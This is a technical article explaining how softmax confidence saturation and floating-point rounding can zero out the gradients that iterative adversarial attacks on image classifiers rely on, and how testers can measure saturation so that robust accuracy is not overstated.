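# Confidence saturation in deep classifiers and its effect on iterative adversarial attacks

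## Softmax confidence and how iterative attacks use it

Confidence saturation occurs when a neural-network classifier gives its predicted class a probability so close to 1 that further evidence for that class hardly changes it. This matters mostly for security testing, in which researchers attack a classifier themselves to estimate how easily someone could fool it. The usual attacks alter an input over many small steps, each following a gradient computed from that probability. When the classifier is saturated, the gradient becomes very small, and rounding can make it exactly zero. The attack may then fail, making the classifier look harder to fool than it is.

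### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger. The direction of the change matters more than its size, and finding a good direction is an optimisation problem.

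*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) states the problem formally. The classifier correctly assigns an input $x$ to class $y$, and the attacker may change $x$ by at most a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A point $x'$ is adversarial if the classifier assigns it to a different class, its distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and it is still a valid input (for an image, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1). Most evaluations measure distance by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or by the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.031, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

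Attackers also differ in what they know. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defence around it, but not the outcome of any random choices the defence makes at test time. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but can query the classifier and see its answers, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that these fool the real one too. Accuracy can be much lower under white-box attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred examples.

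Those percentages are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. A robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured figure can overstate the true one but never understate it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such figures are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published classifiers with a stronger set of attacks. In all cases but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

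### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and its probability is the confidence. The logit margin $\Delta$ is the largest logit minus the second largest. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes the confidence but not the predicted class, so two classifiers can predict the same class for every input with very different confidence.

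With two classes the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A margin of 2 gives 0.88, a margin of 5 gives 0.993, and a margin of 10 gives 0.99995. At a margin of 20 the confidence is about two parts in a billion below 1. The confidence is saturated in this range, since doubling the margin from 10 to 20 changes it by less than one part in 20,000. The same pattern holds with more classes, because the total probability of the wrong classes is at most $(K-1)e^{-\Delta}$.

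### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the input.

To see how the loss responds to a single logit $z_j$, differentiate the two terms separately. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ if $j$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_j}$ divided by the sum of exponentials, which is just $p_j$. Hence

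$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y].$$

The gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the gradient is $(-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$. When the correct class has a probability of 0.999, no entry exceeds 0.001 in magnitude.

The attacker cannot set logits directly, so the chain rule carries the gradient back to the input. This gives $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$. The probabilities sum to 1, so $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of all the wrong classes' probabilities, and the terms regroup into

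$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, start their study of rounding errors from this form. Each $\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$ is the direction in input space along which wrong class $i$ gains on the correct class fastest, and the loss weights that direction by the probability of class $i$. It helps to take out the total weight:

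$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1 - p_y) \sum_{i \neq y} q_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}.$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of useful directions. The factor in front depends only on confidence and goes to zero as confidence goes to 1.

Suppose two binary classifiers are identical except that the second has logits ten times as large, and that on some input their margins are 2 and 20. They have the same adversarial examples. The factor $1 - p_y$ is 0.12 for the first and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the second. The second classifier's logit gradients are ten times as large, but its input gradient is still nearly six million times smaller.

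The derivation so far assumes an untargeted attack, which can succeed with any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen class $t$ and lowers the cross-entropy loss for $t$ instead. By the same algebra, the gradient of this loss is $\sum_{i \neq t} p_i \nabla_x(z_i - z_t)$. On a clean input with $p_y$ near 1, this is close to the full $\nabla_x(z_y - z_t)$, and it fades only once the target class is nearly certain. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes how the target's margin grows quickly under cross-entropy and then levels off. In exact arithmetic, saturation therefore weakens an untargeted cross-entropy attack from its first step if the clean input is already saturated, but it weakens a targeted attack only after that attack has succeeded.

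### Attacks within a fixed budget

*AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient-based attacks and divides them into fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack searches for the worst input within a given budget $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry:

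$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}).$$

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into the basic iterative method, which takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x_n, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clipping resets any pixel value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest limit. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, they set $\alpha = 1$ and ran the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps, or 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this rule by rough judgement, to let the input reach the edge of the budget without requiring too much computation. A step count from such a run depends partly on $\alpha$, because an adversarial example at $\ell_\infty$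 distance $d$ takes at least $d/\alpha$ steps to reach.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, has almost the same update:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\big(x_n + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x_n, y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection onto the set of allowed inputs, meaning that it replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this is clipping again, so the practical difference from the basic iterative method is that PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart from several. (The name says "descent" although the untargeted attack climbs the loss; it descends the negative of the loss.)

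Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss rose and levelled off within a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off at a lower loss than PGD with an adaptive step size. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that the attack has found the worst input, and running more steps at the same step size may not help.

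### Attacks that seek the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack has to satisfy the constraint that the predicted label changes. Gradient descent cannot handle this constraint directly because the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful derivative.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gets round this by treating the classifier as linear near the current point. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ is the logit gap $|z_k - z_y|$ divided by the length of $\nabla_x(z_k - z_y)$. DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class and moves the input straight to the nearest estimated boundary. Because the real boundary is curved, it repeats these steps from the new point until the label changes. It lengthens the final perturbation by 2% so that the input crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it.

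The nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up, because the distance depends on the gradient of the logit gap as well as its size. If one class trails by 8 logits and the gap has a gradient of length 4, its boundary is about 2 units away. If another trails by 12 with a gradient of length 10, its boundary is only about 1.2 units away, so DeepFool steps toward that boundary. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the gap and its gradient equally, so the estimated distance does not change, however confident the classifier becomes. This holds if DeepFool works on logits. If it uses softmax probabilities, it too can encounter vanishing gradients.

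DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that fools the network, but it comes much closer than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. On GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image vector's length. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% at the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images.

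Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fold the constraint into the objective. Their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ is a function that drops to zero or below when the target class wins, and $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. Their preferred $f$ is a margin loss, a difference of logits without softmax:

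$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ is the lead in logits that the target class must reach before $f$ stops decreasing. At $\kappa = 0$, the target class only needs to have the highest logit. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner searched for $c$ in 20 rounds of bisection and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser in each round.

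They also tried functions $f$ built on the target's softmax probability. The gradient was saturated near the clean image, where it averaged about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, compared with $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. As a result, no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. Starting the search required a $c$ of around a million, but once the image had changed a little, the same $c$ outweighed the distance term, and the search quickly moved to whatever misclassification was easiest to reach.

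### Why the size of the gradient does not matter to PGD

PGD doesn't need such a balance, and its sign function removes the gradient's size. It uses the sign because, as *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) explains, $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient raises a linear approximation of the loss more than any other step that changes no pixel value by more than $\alpha$. For an $\ell_2$ limit, the best step is the gradient divided by its length and multiplied by $\alpha$. Making the gradient six million times smaller changes neither step.

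Saturation can still change the gradient's direction slightly. As all the logits grow in proportion, the weights $q_i$ concentrate on the runner-up class, so the attack moves the input almost entirely toward that class. This usually doesn't make the attack less effective.

The sign function also restricts the direction of each step. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that it maps every gradient entry to $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, which leaves only eight possible directions in a two-dimensional input space. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) likewise criticizes the loss of magnitude information, but notes that sign steps remain the usual choice for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

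An optimiser that steps in proportion to the raw gradient has no such protection. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* reports input gradients with lengths between 0.003 and 0.000002, in an image space where two random points are roughly 18 to 40 apart. If the gradient stayed at the lower figure and the step size were 1, the attack would need half a million steps to travel one unit. The tutorial solves this by dividing each gradient by its length. Adam does something similar for each coordinate, which offsets a uniformly small gradient but cannot fix the imbalance between two terms that Carlini and Wagner encountered.

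The discussion so far assumes exact arithmetic. Under purely mathematical saturation, the probabilities of the wrong classes are tiny but positive and the gradient is tiny but nonzero, so PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, still works. Numerical saturation begins when finite-precision arithmetic stores a probability as exactly 1 or exactly 0. If this makes the computed gradient exactly zero, its sign is also zero and PGD stops moving. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that multiplying a classifier's logits by a large enough finite constant makes PGD on cross-entropy get stuck, even though the classifier's decisions, and therefore its adversarial examples, don't change. Rounding may also corrupt some entries of the gradient before all of them become zero. As confidence rises, the raw-gradient attack therefore slows down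 gradually, while the sign-based attack doesn't slow down until numerical errors affect the gradient.

### Gradient masking

Numerical saturation is one cause of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attack find them. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a model often remains vulnerable to adversarial examples built on a smoother substitute model. In one test, a model trained to resist perturbations of size 0.15 still misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples built on a substitute, but training with perturbations of size 0.3 stopped the attack.

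*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines gradient masking broadly, to include gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, whether or not the defender intended this. The definition is useful here because a saturated classifier can defeat an attack even if nobody designed it as a defence. Masking can also occur without saturation. Goodfellow's example is a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before it reaches the network. The rounding barely affects the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, whatever the classifier's confidence.

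*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating gradient masking as a matter of degree. Masking also depends on the attack. A gradient of length $10^{-9}$ with accurate signs is good enough for PGD but nearly useless to an optimiser whose steps scale with the gradient's length. Masking has often misled researchers. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

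Researchers use black-box attacks to check the results of gradient-based ones, because a black-box attack does not need the model's gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from changes in the model's output under small random perturbations. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except a Laplace-kernel classifier, and the paper concludes that only this classifier masks its gradients. The evidence that this classifier masks its gradients is stronger than the evidence that the others do not. If SPSA beats PGD, then PGD missed adversarial examples, but if SPSA does worse, its gradient estimates may just have been poor, since most of these runs used 16 samples per gradient.

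## Why trained networks become nearly certain, and how to measure it

Saturation is an ordinary result of training with the cross-entropy loss. Even after a network classifies all its training examples correctly, larger logits lower the loss, so training keeps enlarging them. How far they grow depends on the optimiser, the regularisation and the length of training.

### Why margins keep growing

The logit margin $\Delta$ compares the top class only with the runner-up, so with more than two classes it doesn't determine the confidence. A combined margin, which compares the correct class with all the wrong classes at once, does:

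$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}.$$

The probability of the correct class is exactly $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. On a correctly classified input, $m$ lies between $\Delta - \log(K-1)$ and $\Delta$, so the two margins differ by at most 2.2 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand.

If a network classifies its whole training set correctly, the correct class has the highest score on every example. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles the gap between that score and each of the others, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Doubling them again always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights.

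Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in the linear case. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. After $t$ steps of gradient descent the weight vector is

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The length of the weight vector therefore grows like $\log t$, while the training loss falls like $1/t$. The same growth holds for cross-entropy with several classes.

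The margin $m$ grows logarithmically with training time $t$ because the gradient shrinks as the margin rises. The factor $1-p_y$ that weakens an attack on a confident classifier also weakens the training signal. In the simplest model, the margin grows at a rate of $e^{-m}$, which gives $m = \log t$ plus a correction that fades. Each further unit of margin therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Examples closest to the boundary have a margin of about $\log t$, while an example three times as far away has about $3\log t$, so easy inputs can saturate long before hard ones.

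Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last weight layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because larger logits made the network much more confident in its remaining mistakes, even though it made fewer of them.

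The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, for example when the last layer trains on features that have stopped changing. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar effect one layer earlier, where some softmax losses push the features outward without limit. The paper notes that batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, prevents this in practice. Batch normalisation doesn't cap the margins, though, because the weights of the last layer can still grow. Normalised features actually bring the last layer closer to the conditions of the theorem.

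*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for nonlinear networks. The researchers trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113. After training accuracy reached 100%, the gradients aligned strongly with a direction that scales up the logits without changing any prediction. When they removed that component from the updates, the networks generalised quickly and skipped the usual long phase of overfitting. These tasks are unusually easy to memorise, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show how strongly it acts in a large image classifier.

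### When the margins outgrow the arithmetic

A computer stores a number with a fixed number of significant binary digits, $p$. Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit first, so for a correctly classified input the denominator becomes $1 + e^{-m}$. Once $m$ exceeds about $p \log 2$, $e^{-m}$ is smaller than $2^{-p}$, and both the denominator and the confidence round to exactly 1.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives this threshold as 5.5 for bfloat16, 16.6 for float32 and 36.7 for float64. The paper uses "logit margin" for $m$, not $\Delta$. The same formula gives 7.6 for float16. Because $\Delta$ can exceed $m$, each threshold corresponds to a range of $\Delta$ that widens with the number of classes.

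| Format | Significant bits | Confidence rounds to 1 above $m$ of | Corresponding $\Delta$, 10 classes | Corresponding $\Delta$, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 5.5–7.7 | 5.5–12.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 7.6–9.8 | 7.6–14.5 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | 16.6–18.8 | 16.6–23.5 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | 36.7–38.9 | 36.7–43.6 |

In the CIFAR-10 run, a mean training loss of 0.00003 implies a mean combined margin of at least 10.4. That bound is well above the bfloat16 threshold of 5.5 but below the float32 threshold of 16.6. If the margin grows purely logarithmically, going from the first threshold to the second takes about 65,000 times as many steps, so plain gradient descent would rarely bring the hardest examples to numerical saturation in float32. Easy examples can saturate much sooner.

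Adam, the optimiser that many researchers use by default, removes much of this slowdown. It divides each gradient $g$ by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the perturbation budget), so a steady gradient produces a step proportional to

$$\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}.$$

While $|g|$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, the step keeps its full size even as the gradient shrinks. Once the gradient falls below $\epsilon$, the steps shrink too, and weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, can balance them. Barron and colleagues calculate that the margin then settles near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, or 18.4 for the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. In their experiments on modular addition, the margins levelled off where the formula says they should. Without weight decay the margins kept rising, and with $\epsilon = 0$ they reached about 81 before the gradients became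 too small to store.

The default setting thus lets margins grow slightly past the float32 threshold. Reaching this threshold can disrupt training, because standard code rounds the correct class's gradient to zero while the wrong classes keep theirs. When Barron and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on one arithmetic task, its test accuracy fell from 61% to 23% after the margin reached 16.6. With a version of cross-entropy that avoids the rounding, accuracy kept rising to 85%. Sudden loss spikes after the training loss has flattened near zero therefore hint at numerical saturation, although they can have other causes.

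### What calibration studies have found

Most published measurements of confidence come from research on calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

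Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of their day were much too confident. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, an older five-layer design. The error was 4.6% for the same kind of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% for a 152-layer one on ImageNet. It rose with depth and width, with batch normalisation and with weaker weight decay, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that these factors caused it. They explain the overconfidence by the mechanism described above, in which a network that already classifies almost all its training data correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident.

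Guo and colleagues also found that dividing all logits by a single constant $T$ corrects most of the calibration error. The developer fits $T$ on held-out data after training. This method, called temperature scaling, cut the CIFAR-100 ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. When the researchers let each class have its own scaling factor, the fitted factors came out nearly equal, so these networks were overconfident mostly because the overall scale of their logits was too large.

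Later architectures did not follow this trend. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Two Vision Transformers of different sizes had calibration errors of 1.0% and 1.7%. Increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, which is consistent with margins growing during training. Most of the networks were still slightly overconfident on ordinary test images.

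A network's age or accuracy does not reliably indicate how confident it will be. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models are often underconfident on data like their training data, and that their calibration error can fall as image corruption gets worse, even as accuracy drops. Networks tend to become overconfident on unfamiliar data, and initial underconfidence cancels part of that. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same fall in calibration error in one family of models and did not count it as better calibration. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, was less well calibrated on familiar data than the Vision Transformer, but temperature scaling largely corrected this.

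A well-calibrated network can still be saturated. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on photographs of house numbers, and it had a test error of about 2% and a calibration error of only 0.44%. Its mean confidence must therefore have been about 98%, and its confidence in many predictions was probably much closer to 100%. Calibration error also barely changes when the confidence of a correct prediction rises from 0.99999 to a value stored as exactly 1, but the gradient may vanish.

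### Confidence far from the training data

Calibration studies measure confidence on images that resemble the training set, or on corrupted versions of them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies inputs much further away, for networks that use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It proves that for almost every input $x$, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as the scaling factor $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

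The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. Its activations divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits have the form $Vx + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so the point eventually stays in one region. There the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$. The margin between the class with the largest entry in $Vx$ and every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

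The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, because otherwise their logits could rise together. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the effect, since dividing the logits by $T$ only means that the input must be further from the data to reach the same confidence. By contrast, the logits of a radial basis function network are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data all the bumps fade, so the probabilities become nearly equal.

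A more serious limit is that the theorem requires an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To test the effect in practice, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the scaled images back to the valid range, more than 98% still received a confidence above 95%. Mean confidence on smoothed noise without scaling was lower, at 0.46 for the MNIST network and 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network, which averaged 0.95 on its own test images.

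An iterative attack's changes are too small to reach the distances in the theorem. But the same linear growth lets an attack that continues past the decision boundary keep enlarging the wrong class's margin. When Hein and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network with 80 steps of PGD and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the network's mean confidence on the resulting images rounded to 1.000. An attack can therefore take a classifier from saturation in the correct class to saturation in a wrong one.

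### How training choices limit confidence

Adding weight decay to the loss gives it a minimum at finite weights. The penalty grows with the weights while the benefit of a larger margin shrinks exponentially, so at some point further growth adds more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss. Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet and found that calibration kept improving as they raised it well past the value that was best for accuracy.

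Label smoothing changes the target instead. In place of a probability of 1 for the correct class, the network trains toward $1 - s + s/K$, with $s/K$ for each wrong class. The loss on an example is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities, and this happens at a finite margin:

$$\Delta = \log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-s)}{s}\right).$$

With ten classes and label smoothing of $s = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.91 and a margin of 4.5, and it rises beyond that point. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers with different amounts of smoothing and found that it shifts confidence much as temperature scaling does, but without fitting the shift to data. After they applied temperature scaling to every network, those trained without smoothing were the best calibrated.

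Logit normalisation limits the margin directly. It divides each input's logit vector by its length and by a constant $\tau$. Two entries of a vector of length 1 can differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the margin cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}/\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$ the limit is 14.1, which keeps the confidence below 1 in float32 if the software sums the exponentials accurately, though it can still round to 1 in bfloat16. If the developer normalises the logits only during training, the raw logits used at inference have no such limit.

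Adversarial training, in which the network trains on the outputs of an attack such as PGD, should also restrain confidence. Scaling up the logits is guaranteed to lower the loss only if the network classifies every training example correctly. On a misclassified example, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the scale of the logits. Attacked images are harder to fit than clean ones, so more of them usually remain misclassified, which limits the growth of the logits. This limit would not apply to a network large enough to fit the attacked images as well.

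The effect can depend on which inputs the training covers. Hein and colleagues trained networks to stay uncertain on noise images and on the most confidently classified points around them. On CIFAR-10, this reduced mean confidence on adversarial images from 1.000 to 0.633 but left it at 0.95 on clean test images. *Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a form of adversarial training that creates several perturbed copies of each image and selects among them, partly to avoid overconfident outputs. The need for this extra step suggests that ordinary adversarial training doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Someone testing an adversarially trained classifier should expect less saturation than in a comparable standard one, but should still measure it.

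### Why lower confidence is not robustness

Temperature scaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive constant, so it changes neither the decision boundary nor which inputs are adversarial. The same is true of normalising a trained network's logits, even though the divisor differs from input to input. Rescaling may lower the measured robust accuracy, because an attack that had stalled due to rounding in the gradients can then succeed.

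Weight decay, label smoothing and logit squeezing (a penalty on large logits) all act during training, so they change the weights and can move the boundary. But a fall in confidence doesn't show that the boundary has moved away from the data. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. Confidence on the attacked images differed clearly between settings, but the accuracy curves kept crossing as the attack grew stronger, so no amount of weight decay was consistently more robust than the others.

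Replacing softmax with separate class probabilities that didn't have to sum to 1 had a similar effect. Confidence on attacked images fell, and accuracy was better than with softmax for perturbations below about 0.1 but worse above that. A single-step attack is too weak to establish how robust any of these networks were, but the experiments show that a training change can lower confidence without making a network consistently harder to fool.

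### Measuring saturation on clean inputs

To measure saturation, the tester should run the clean test set through the classifier with the same weights, preprocessing and number format that the attack will use, and save the logits. Mixed-precision software may compute most layers in 16 bits and the softmax in 32, so the tester should check which format the softmax and the loss run in, and the precision of the logits they receive.

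The next step is to convert the saved logits to float64 and compute $\Delta$ and $m$ for every input. The conversion keeps the measurement from adding its own rounding errors, but it cannot recover digits that the network has already lost. In bfloat16, for instance, logits between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so the margins will be coarse.

A histogram of the margins $m$ is more informative than one of the confidences. Inputs with margins of 10, 20 and 40 all fall in the last confidence bin, although a margin of 10 may be safe in float32 and a margin of 40 may saturate even float64. Marking the thresholds from the table on the margin histogram shows how much of the test set lies beyond each one and how much lies just short of it. Correctly classified inputs are best plotted separately, because only they can count toward robust accuracy.

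The thresholds assume that the software sums the exponentials accurately, so the tester should also count the confidences that the software actually stores as exactly 1. For example, if 999 wrong classes each trail the correct one by 18 logits, the combined margin is only 11.1. Their total probability is about 0.000015, which is easily large enough to change the result when added to 1 in float32. But if the program starts from 1 and adds the 999 terms one at a time, each is too small to change the total, and the confidence comes out as exactly 1.

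At every epoch of training, Prieto and colleagues recorded the share of examples for which the sum of all the exponentials equalled the exponential of the correct class alone. Such examples appeared earlier in float32 than in float64. A tester can also compare precisions on a finished classifier by repeating the softmax in float64. If an input's confidence is 1 only in the lower precision, the softmax has lost information that the logits still contain. If the confidence is also 1 in float64, then float64 isn't precise enough either.

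Another useful measurement is the number of wrong-class probabilities stored as exactly 0. In float32 and bfloat16, these zeros require a logit gap of roughly 88 or more, so they are much rarer than confidences of 1. Float16 covers a narrower range of magnitudes, so a gap of 10 to 17 can be enough, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers.

These counts should be broken down by class. If a classifier with ten equally common classes stores a confidence of 1 for every image of one class and no others, the overall share is only 10%. An attack that cannot move from such inputs would make that class look perfectly robust. Inputs with a stored confidence of 1 are at risk, but their gradients may not be zero, because standard code can keep small gradients for the wrong classes after the confidence has rounded to 1.

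## Checking whether saturation has removed the attack's gradient

On a saturated input, finite-precision arithmetic removes the cross-entropy gradient in two stages. In float32, the correct class's contribution to the gradient becomes zero once the combined margin $m$ exceeds about 17, because the confidence rounds to 1. The wrong classes' contributions become zero once their logits trail the correct class's by about 87 to 104, because their probabilities are too small to store. Between these limits, PGD still moves the input, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Beyond them, PGD doesn't move the input, and the evaluation counts it as robust.

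### Where 32-bit arithmetic loses the gradient

As the previous section explained, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 in float32 once $m$ exceeds $24 \log 2 \approx 16.6$. The gradient entry for the correct class is $p_y - 1$, so its computed value is exactly zero beyond this threshold.

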